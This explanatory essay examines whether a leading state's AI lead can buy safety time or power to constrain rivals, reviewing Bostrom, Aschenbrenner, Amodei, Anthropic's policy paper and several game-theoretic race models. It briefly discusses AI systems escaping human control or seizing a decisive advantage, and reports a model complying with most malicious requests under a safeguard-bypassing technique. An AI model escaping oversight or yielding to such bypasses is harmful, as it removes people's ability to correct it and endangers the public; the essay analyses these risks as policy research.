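# Military primacy as an AI safety strategy: can the leading state impose constraints on others?

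## What the strategy claims and who defends it

A state has military primacy when it is clearly ahead of every rival in military power or in the technology that produces it. Some governments, companies and writers think primacy in AI would also be the safest arrangement for everyone. They think one state, nearly always the United States, should stay well ahead, build its own systems carefully, and use its lead to limit what others build.

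Defenders of the strategy worry that developers may build AI systems they cannot control, and that states or terrorists may use AI to make new weapons. Competition makes both risks harder to deal with, because a developer who stops to run tests may lose first place to one who doesn't. A state's lead is the number of months a rival would need to reach its present capability. A large enough lead should ease the pressure to skip tests, and it might also give the leader the means to constrain others.

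The claim has four steps:

1. The leading state can gain a lead in AI and keep it.
2. The lead gives it power over its rivals.
3. It uses the lead for safety, rather than to go faster or to win other things.
4. Rivals comply with its limits, instead of racing harder, sabotaging the leader or fighting.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A state might have a long lead and great power over its rivals, and use both to get better terms of trade. Or it might be able to defeat a rival in war but have no way to make that rival close a laboratory. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz complains that people who want the United States to race usually argue for that conclusion without spelling out the premises: that AI could give a superpower dominance, that American dominance would be good, and that the United States can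 achieve it soon enough to justify the investment. Even if all three hold, a plan that looks good for a country considered alone can look much worse once its rivals respond.

### Time for care, or power to stop others

Some advocates defend a weak version of the claim, in which a lead mainly gives the leading state time to slow down when something looks dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the safety of future AI systems at OpenAI, illustrates this with numbers in *The Free World Must Prevail* (June 2024). He expects a period in which AI systems improve themselves very quickly on the way to superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. In the middle of that period, developers might have to stop for six months to make sure they could still control what they were building. If the rival didn't stop too, a state that had been two years ahead would still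 lead by eighteen months, while one that had been two months ahead would be four months behind.

In this version, the leader needs only a lead and the will to use it for careful work. It needs no power over anyone, so long as nobody attacks it in the meantime. But the rival will still be working when the leader has finished, and may build the dangerous system anyway a year or two later. Its care helps with that only if the leader has found defences by then, or has worked out safety methods that the rival is willing to copy.

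That is why most advocates adopt the strong version, in which a lead gives the leader the power to stop others. The strong version needs all four steps. It also relies on the same lead as the weak version, so a leader that spends fifteen months of a two-year lead on safety work has nine months left to bargain with. Aschenbrenner proposes to "cash in" parts of the lead for safety and to use the lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, but he doesn't say how he would divide it.

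A leading state could try to constrain a rival in three ways. It can refuse to supply chips, the machines that make them, or access to its best models. It would do this mainly through export controls, which are laws that ban the sale of listed goods or technology to listed countries or require a licence for it. It can bargain from strength, offering benefits to a rival that accepts limits and threatening one that refuses. Or it can use force, from secretly sabotaging a data centre to going to war.

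Denying inputs is appealing largely because it doesn't require the rival's agreement, though the rival can smuggle, find other suppliers or learn to make the goods itself. Bargaining works only if the rival decides to give way, which depends heavily on what the leader asks for. Deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from doing something they have not done, while compellence uses a threat to make them stop or undo what they are already doing. Chinese laboratories already train advanced models, so an order to halt would be compellence. A warning against some future step, such as handing AI research over to AI systems entirely, would be deterrence.

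A preventive war is one a state starts to keep a rival from becoming stronger. The leading state might start one to protect its lead, or a trailing state might do so because it expects the leader to become unstoppable. Some strategists want states to openly threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

### How a lead of months could become dominance

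A lead of a few months in most technologies does not give anyone power over a great nation. The argument that AI is different goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. All of these can solve global coordination problems, including arms races.

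Nine years later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position from which somebody could create one. A project has this advantage if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He argued that whether any project gets there depends on how the gap between the two leading projects compares with the speed of the takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. To get a sense of plausible gaps, he looked at six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century. The follower took about 49 months to match the first fission bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb and 60 for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. For satellites, crewed spaceflight and intercontinental missiles, the gap was one to four months.

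A takeoff lasting days or weeks would end before a follower had begun its own, while one lasting decades would leave several projects close together. In Bostrom's most instructive case, which lies between these, a project takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence. It needs nine months to reach the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to reach superintelligence. If the leader starts six months before the follower, it reaches superintelligence in month 12, and the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. The leader could disable the competing project during those three months.

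Bostrom treats the rate at which a system improves as the effort applied to it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. In one illustration, the difficulty falls as the system's capability, *I*, rises. While outsiders supply a constant effort *c*, capability follows d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and he sets *c* so that capability doubles every 18 months. From the crossover onwards, the system adds its own effort, and the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the curve goes to infinity 18 months after the crossover, though physical limits would flatten it before then.

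If two projects follow that curve six months apart, the follower has 79% of the leader's capability when the leader reaches the crossover, and about 13% seventeen months later. If growth had stayed at a steady doubling every 18 months, the follower would have remained at 79%. So a lead of a few months turns into a widening gap only if growth stays faster than exponential for long enough. Bostrom offered the curves as illustrations and said that nobody had established how hard improvement would be in the range that matters. He also listed forces that narrow the gap, above all imitation. Followers can steal or copy ideas, and just knowing that something works helps them build it.

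Bostrom doubted that a human organisation with a decisive strategic advantage would always use it. Its leaders might be unwilling to accept the losses, be unsure of the outcome, or fear that a smaller group of insiders would turn on them next. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. He thought these inhibitions would weaken as the advantage grew, and that a state able to disarm everyone else without hurting anybody would be far more tempted to do it.

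None of this is a recommendation. Bostrom thought a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and warned that a bad one would be worse than a bad state, because no healthier country would be left to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. He was also writing about projects in general, so a company or the AI itself could hold the advantage.

### Winning first and negotiating afterwards

Aschenbrenner turned this into a national strategy. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead can decide a war. An American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground campaign of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the technological gap at 20 to 30 years. Superintelligence, he argues, could get through decades of military research in a few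 years, so a lead of one to three years might give as large an advantage as the coalition had. He thinks such a lead would even be enough to neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors.

The Gulf War is good evidence that technology can destroy an army in the open. It is weaker evidence that a state could impose limits on AI, which would have to bind laboratories inside the rival's territory for years. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left the Iraqi government in place. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later war in Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and, in his judgement, failed to get the political result it wanted. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that none of those opponents faced anything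 like superintelligence, but the case would then depend much more on a forecast of what superintelligence could do than on the Gulf War.

He does not trust a treaty signed before the race is over. He notes that the superpowers could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by cheating. He therefore wants the United States to secure its lead first and, once it is clear that it will prevail, offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety norms and a ban on spreading the dangerous technology. His precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which he describes as backed by American military power.

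A rival that can see it is about to lose for good has its strongest reason to attack just before the offer arrives. Aschenbrenner wants the deal partly to avoid last-ditch sabotage, and he predicts a big incentive to disable the other side's computing centres before that side pulls away. He does not explain why China should believe the promise, which it would have no means of enforcing after an American victory of the kind he describes.

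He is also much less sure of the first step than his essay's title suggests. In 2024 he thought China could build power stations faster than the United States and could easily steal the key research from badly guarded American laboratories, which would wipe out the lead. He also had a stake in the subject. According to Aalborg University, which set the essay as course reading, he founded an AI investment fund after OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and the fund came to manage over $1.5 billion.

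### The argument from an AI company

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar plan through different reasoning. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) mostly describes the good that powerful AI could do, in medicine for example, but Amodei is less hopeful about war and government. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace by itself, and he fears that it will make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore wants democracies to have the advantage when powerful AI arrives.

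Amodei called his proposal an "entente strategy", a name he took from a then forthcoming paper by the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, grow its AI industry quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in the benefits of AI to countries that supported it (the "carrot"). As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than fighting a stronger enemy. Amodei hoped this might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, an "eternal 1991", but said it would be very difficult and require extraordinarily wise decisions.

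Amodei's proposal includes all three means of constraint, though force appears only as a background threat. But while Aschenbrenner wants a lead largely to keep control of superintelligence, Amodei is concerned in this passage with who governs the world that AI produces, so a coalition could get everything he asks for and still build a system it couldn't control.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper that sets out two scenarios for competition between the United States and China, returns to the safety argument. The company estimated the American lead at several months or more and thought prompt action could extend it to 12 to 24 months. Nearly all the measures it proposes would deny Chinese developers inputs for building AI. It wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment,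 and punish distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It also wants the government to promote American AI abroad. Chip controls matter most in this plan because they limit a rival's compute, the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI models.

Anthropic gives two reasons why the longer lead would be safer. First, in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Second, it says talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. In the better of its two scenarios, the lead also gives the United States leverage over China on AI governance and trade. Anthropic expects the contest to continue indefinitely, with no final victory, so its paper is more modest than Aschenbrenner's.

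The company offers some evidence that Chinese laboratories take less care. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but it doesn't show that a longer American lead would make American companies more careful, since they would still be racing each other. The company simply asserts its view on the talks. It gives no case in which a state far ahead got a better safety agreement than a state slightly ahead, and it doesn't say how many of the 12 to 24 months American laboratories should spend going slower. Amodei himself called for a slowdown in September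 2026.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants restricted. Every measure on its list would weaken a rival or help American companies sell abroad. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and Anthropic would presumably also gain from selling freely in a calmer world. But its estimates of what the controls achieve need support from people without a financial stake in them.

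### Two rival views of where AI is going

The strategy makes most sense to people who already hold a particular view of the future. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three such views. One of its four co-authors, Andrea Miotti, founded ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so the co-authors also have a side in the dispute.

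The strong version of the strategy belongs to what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, which predicts that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. On this view, once AI takes over AI research, the leader's advantage grows on its own, and the leader uses it to build weapons that neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. The leader could then shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by attack. Amadori and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope for a diplomatic ending instead, and that neither confidently predicts an American win. Both argue that the United States must race, which is a weaker claim than saying that racing will work.

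The doctrine assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it, which the extinction doctrine denies. Supporters of the extinction doctrine agree that AI will advance quickly and become immensely powerful, but they expect that nobody will control it and that humanity will die out or permanently lose its say over the future. If they are right, winning the race gives a country no power over its rivals and only determines where the disaster starts. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that has campaigned for a pause in advanced AI, argues along these lines in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, which calls the entente plan fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests. The weak version can survive the objection, at least partly. Someone who expects to lose control by default has good reason to want a few more months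 of safety research, provided that the leader does stop and that the methods it needs can be found in that time.

Supporters of the replacement doctrine do not expect AI to produce a military technology that lets one state prevail over all the others. They expect it to take over many human tasks and speed up science and the economy, while causing serious harms such as unemployment and mass manipulation. If they are right, a lead in AI would help a state in trade and war, as other technological leads do, but a nuclear-armed rival could still refuse its terms. Denying that rival the inputs to AI would slow it down, but the leader would not win the victory on which the proposed deal depends.

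Many people hold parts of more than one doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge. Aschenbrenner, for example, expects AI to provide decisive military power but also fears losing control of it. People's views on control and on military power largely determine which version of the primacy argument they can make.

If a lead gives a state time to be careful and power over others, it does so for any state that holds it, so a Chinese strategist could use the same reasoning to justify a Chinese lead and limits on American laboratories. American advocates therefore need a further premise, that their side would use the power better. Aschenbrenner defends it by arguing that free societies can correct their mistakes, and Amodei by arguing that AI in authoritarian hands would be too terrible to contemplate. The Chinese government has no reason to accept these arguments, whether or not they are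 right.

It is also uncertain whether the Chinese government, too, wanted a decisive advantage from AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a project modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mateusz cites, found that the commission gave no evidence for its claims that China was pursuing such AI to gain a decisive advantage. In early 2025 Mateusz himself thought that the Chinese Communist Party mostly wanted particular applications of AI, and that an American crash programme might start the race the commission meant to win.

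## What formal models say about leads, safety and racing

The weak version of the primacy argument holds that a developer with a long lead can take the time to be careful. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have modeled this idea as games, simplified situations in which each player chooses its best response to what the others do. These games show whether a conclusion follows from its supporters' assumptions, and which assumption it depends on. They cannot establish the chance of a real disaster, because their inputs are guesses.

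### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started this literature with a very simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s*, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

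A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but every precaution makes it easier to overtake. If it picks safety *s*, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and its AI then works with about that probability. If the follower accepts defeat instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*). The two options are equally good for the follower when

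*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* = Δ / *e*.

The leader can choose any level of safety up to that one without tempting the follower to overtake. If Δ is at least *e*, the leader can choose complete safety.

In this model, a lead of 1 is as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If enmity is 0.8, a leader with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.125, and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. With a lead of 0.6, it chooses 0.75, and the chance falls to 25%. (The follower gains nothing by overtaking it, because that would mean cutting its own safety to 0.15, and accepting defeat is also worth 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15.) The leader wins in both cases, so safety here depends on the size of the lead rather than on being first.

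This is the best theoretical support for the third of the four steps, that a leader uses its lead for safety. The leader in the model is careful because a disaster would hit it too, not because a law or treaty requires it. But it has no other use for a lead, since a narrow win is worth as much as a wide one. A real leader could use the extra months to earn more money or build more weapons.

In the formula, halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could reduce enmity by building trust between countries, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They found fewer ways to influence the technology itself, but suggested favouring research paths where taking risks gains little.

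### Knowing where the rival stands

The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. Suppose two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and 2. Averaged over all possible draws, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster if both teams know both capabilities and 33% if each knows only its own. If neither knows even its own, both choose complete safety and the chance is zero.

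When each team knows both teams' capabilities, there is danger whenever the two are close, however capable they are. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which happens less often than the two being close. A team that knows neither capability has to consider that it might win without cutting safety, in which case cutting it only adds danger. Adding a third team increases the danger in this example, raising the full-knowledge figure from 42% to 53%.

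The result depends on the rule that the team with the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modeled the players as states and let luck affect who wins. A number they call decisiveness determines how much luck matters. At a decisiveness of 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 65% of the time, and at 20 it wins 88% of the time. The more decisive the race, the more a state gains by cutting corners on safety, and the more dangerous the race usually becomes.

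In their simulation, with enmity at 0.9, open capabilities are safer than hidden ones unless decisiveness is above about 6. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close have less reason to cut safety, because a small cut no longer guarantees victory. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own position.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s to illustrate what secrecy can do. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged that belief. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. The United States went on to produce more than 1,000 by 1965. This is a decent example of a leader racing because it thinks it is behind, though building a large stock of missiles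 differs from rushing out the first one.

They also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that minds less chooses less safety, and its rival then chooses less than it would against a more careful opponent. They expect autocracies to be the less careful side. If they are right, American advocates have reason to fear a Chinese win, but also to expect the United States to be less careful in a race against China than in one against, say, Britain.

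### When a bigger catastrophe deters nobody

Many people who favour racing think the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this reasoning in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that racers may overestimate the gains from winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Several models from 2026 reach different conclusions about these incentives, particularly about whether fear of a shared disaster is enough to stop a race.

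The most pessimistic is by the financial economist David Tan. In the model of Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the players are two states, and each decides when to deploy a very powerful AI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and produces a value *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*, close to zero. Otherwise both states suffer ruin, at a cost of *D* each. The payoffs are:

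- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected cost of ruin is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which of the two a state prefers. Suppose the AI is safe with probability 0.8, ruin costs 200, deployment costs 10, and the follower gets nothing. If the prize is worth 50, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 40, so both would rather lead. States prefer leading to following once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is worth its risks only above 62.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If ruin cost 1,000 instead of 200, the top of the region would rise to 262.5, but the bottom would stay at 12.5, so states would be no more willing to wait.

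Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. A larger catastrophe therefore makes a first strike less attractive.

Tan's result assumes that someone is about to deploy. If both states in the example waited, neither would lose anything, and a state that was confident its rival would wait would have no reason to accept an expected loss of 10. Tan acknowledges that the model begins with the race under way and treats the rival's acceleration as a given. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the think tank RAND, in which the players choose before the race starts and can sustain restraint once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. The suicide region therefore describes a state that has given up on stopping its rival, but the model doesn't include a reason for it to give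 up.

A state that thinks it is the safer one has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it believes its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Going first reduces its expected loss from ruin from 60 to 40. That gain of 20 exceeds the 10 it loses by deploying, so it would deploy even if the AI had no other value. Tan calls this the saviour premium. A state with those beliefs isn't making a mistake if its rival really would deploy and is less careful. But both states can believe they are the safer one, and each then has a moral reason to deploy sooner.

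Aschenbrenner and Amodei propose a bargain in which the winner shares the benefits of AI. In the model, a larger share for the follower makes coming second less frightening. In the example above, the suicide region disappears once the follower can count on about 44% of the prize, which is a very generous offer.

### When states would pause out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a model closer to Armstrong's. Two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state avoids that risk but is less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth somewhat less, or nothing if the winner takes everything. The main difference from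 Armstrong's model is that the harm from losing control can exceed the value of a safe win, so a state can prefer losing the race to losing control of AI.

The table uses their formulas to compare evenly matched rivals with a pair in which one state leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a racing state gains on a pausing one. It assumes that the winner takes everything and that luck plays a fairly small part. The first column shows the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

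| Cost of losing control | Level rivals | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

Where the table says "both pause or both race", each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on trust. A lead helps in the fourth row because the leader is willing to pause whatever its rival does. Once the follower knows that, it prefers to pause too, so neither has to trust the other. In the third row, a lead does harm. Evenly matched rivals could have agreed to pause, but if one state leads and pauses, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, and it accepts the risk.

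The leader behaves as the third step requires over most of the table, but the fourth step fails in the two middle rows where the follower races. The leader cannot make the follower pause, so the follower will stop only if it fears a disaster enough.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game with a similar pattern. A player who is always safe expects 59 points against another safe player. Switching to unsafe play would bring 121.6 points if no disaster followed, so mutual safety is stable only if the risk of disaster is at least 51.5%. Mutual unsafe play is stable at any risk up to 92.1%. When the risk is between 51.5% and 92.1%, either way of playing can last once both players have adopted it.

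Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful, which would move the world down the table. Their evidence is open letters, American opinion polls, the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024, and the new government institutes for AI safety. This shows growing concern, but not how the Chinese or American government would compare a disaster with a defeat. Two of the seven co-authors work for Tegmark's group, the Future of Life Institute.

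### Rivals who can watch and respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment and so react to each other, which a single choice between racing and pausing does not allow. The firms maximise profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm's top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. In this model, pacing means advancing no faster than safety does.

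Whether the firms race or keep pace with safety depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains extra growth of (2 − 1) × ½ = 0.5. If the risk of disaster, measured as a rate, is below 0.5, racing is worth it even when the rival races too, and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. If the rival will race regardless, a firm gains 2 × ½ = 1 by racing too. So when the risk is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither wants to slow down alone against a rival that never will. Above 1, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that races.

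Unlike those in Tan's model, these players therefore hold back more when the danger is greater. They can wait without losing the whole future to their rival, and the player in front makes everyone safer by slowing down.

In the equilibrium with pacing, the follower races until it draws level. The leader either pauses to let it catch up or keeps going for a while first, and the two then pace together as equals. The leader therefore gets restraint from its rival by giving up its lead, which is awkward for advocates of primacy. If safety is too far behind, the leader races forever, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety. A wider gap also makes pausing less attractive, because the leader profits from its lead for as long as it lasts and has more profit to lose while the follower catches up. A larger lead can therefore make the leader less careful, which is the opposite of its effect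 in Armstrong's model.

In one example, a leader can slow down until a rival that never stops catches up, and then race again. Its payoff would be 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start, so it races. The leader's decision depends less on its lead than on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's newest models stay hidden for six months and safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if racing is detected quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay. In Armstrong's game, knowledge was dangerous because a team could use it only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In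 Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can also use it to respond to cheating, so knowledge helps to prevent races. A state that wants to pace with a rival needs to see inside the rival's laboratories and open its own, which is hard to combine with the secrecy that protects a lead.

### The race inside the leading country

A state can be far ahead of its rivals while its own laboratories are level with one another. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models that situation as a race between three companies. The race runs from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to use for making AI more capable. A company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and all three share the risk of a catastrophe.

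Each of the three companies gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds. If all three race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A shared limit on research spending, set to maximize their joint payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If only one company adopts the limit, it achieves just 27% of that reduction, because its rivals slow down only a little.

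Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are inputs to the model rather than findings. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies spend half their compute on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule cuts it to 3.8%. The model also assumes that safety research keeps producing useful knowledge at a steady rate. If slowing down produced no such knowledge, it would only prolong the danger, so companies would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

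In a side result, Gan finds that the best common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months gives a takeoff of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe. A country with a year's lead over its nearest foreign rival could adopt roughly that rule without falling behind, if it were willing to use up the whole lead. On these numbers, a year of care reduces the risk greatly but still leaves it enormous. The companies will not accept the delay unless somebody makes all of them do it. Gan argues that even the White House accord of September 2026, under which six companies accepted safety audits, would not slow them, because it does not limit their speed.

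More safety work alone doesn't solve this. In Gan's model, when every company has to spend 25% of its compute on safety rather than 5%, the companies race faster in response, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. They slow to the coordinated pace if every company publishes its discoveries immediately, because nobody can then get ahead. For companies within one country, that is the opposite of primacy. It would also give foreign rivals the discoveries, an effect the model leaves out.

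### Having a lead and winning one

Teams in Armstrong's model are assigned their capabilities and never decide how much to invest in getting ahead, so the formula describes what a team does with a lead it already has. A state that tries to gain a lead, or lengthen a short one, has to use chips, researchers and time that it could have spent on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this point without a formal model, arguing that a race in which everyone puts enormous value on finishing first would shorten the time for safety research, draw resources away from it, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

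The effort can also raise enmity. In Armstrong's model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 has a safety level of 0.6. If a national crash programme widens the lead to 0.4 but enmity rises to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5, so the leader is further ahead but takes more risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that enmity is high between old rivals, and also whenever losing would seriously harm a state's security. Anyone who announces that the winner will set terms for everyone else gives rivals a reason to care more about losing. This is a particular problem for the strong version of the strategy, which needs the rival to see the leader's victory as tolerable.

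A lead can provoke the follower into cutting corners even if the leader gave up nothing to gain it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe analysed a race between states whose knowledge grows over time. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. When they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it cuts corners to get ahead, and the shared danger falls if it draws level. A leader slightly ahead of a very hostile rival may therefore be worse off than one level with it.

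Defenders of primacy can reasonably reply that a leader can widen the gap by slowing its rival instead of speeding up, since only the difference between the two sides counts in Armstrong's formula. Export controls could in principle do this without taking researchers away from safety work. Denial is therefore the form of the strategy that best fits the models, provided that the controls slow the rival and don't raise hostility by more than they add to the lead. The leader must also keep the extra time in reserve until it needs it. If its companies use the wider gap to try to earn more, Fudenberg and Koh's model is a better guide than Armstrong's.

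### What happens after somebody wins

None of these games includes a winner that enforces rules on a loser. Armstrong's model ends when somebody builds the first AI, and Tan's ends when somebody deploys one. Gan counts the danger only until the most advanced systems arrive. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the losing state might keep building its own superintelligence, which would add to the danger and change what both sides choose. Fudenberg and Koh's game can go on forever, but the leader can only change its own speed and cannot stop the follower.

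The models that end with a victory therefore take the second step for granted or make it unnecessary. The loser no longer matters, either because the winner has overwhelming power or because the model does not cover what happens next. A variant by Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests that leaving out the loser makes a large difference. In it, the eventual loser also runs risky tests, so its safety level affects the chance of disaster too. Both sides then have less reason to be careful, since each controls only part of the danger, and the overall risk rises. In the simple model, a lead makes the world safer partly because the risk depends only on the leader's safety level.

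These models also leave out force, so a follower can race, slow down or accept defeat, but it cannot sabotage a data centre or start a war. The leader's precautions cannot frighten other states either, although steps that one state takes for its own safety often make others feel less safe. The models also treat each state as a single player with a single aim. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American president also has an election to win every four years, and may decide for reasons that have little to do with the country's long-term interest.

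Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* comes closest to modelling a rival that accepts limits. The leader shares some of the technical discoveries that put it ahead, and in exchange the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Each side keeps to the pact out of self-interest, so the leader does not need the power to punish. But when the rewards for being first are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is within a certain range.

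## Why a lead alarms rivals, and whether they would sabotage it

Outside the race models, a state that falls behind can also spy, sabotage or go to war. Political scientists have long studied when one state's growing strength drives others to do these things. Their theories bear mainly on the fourth step of the primacy argument, that rivals comply.

### When one state's safety frightens another

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind, even if none of them wants a war. A state that buys tanks because it fears its neighbour gives the neighbour a reason to buy tanks too, and both can end up poorer and in more danger.

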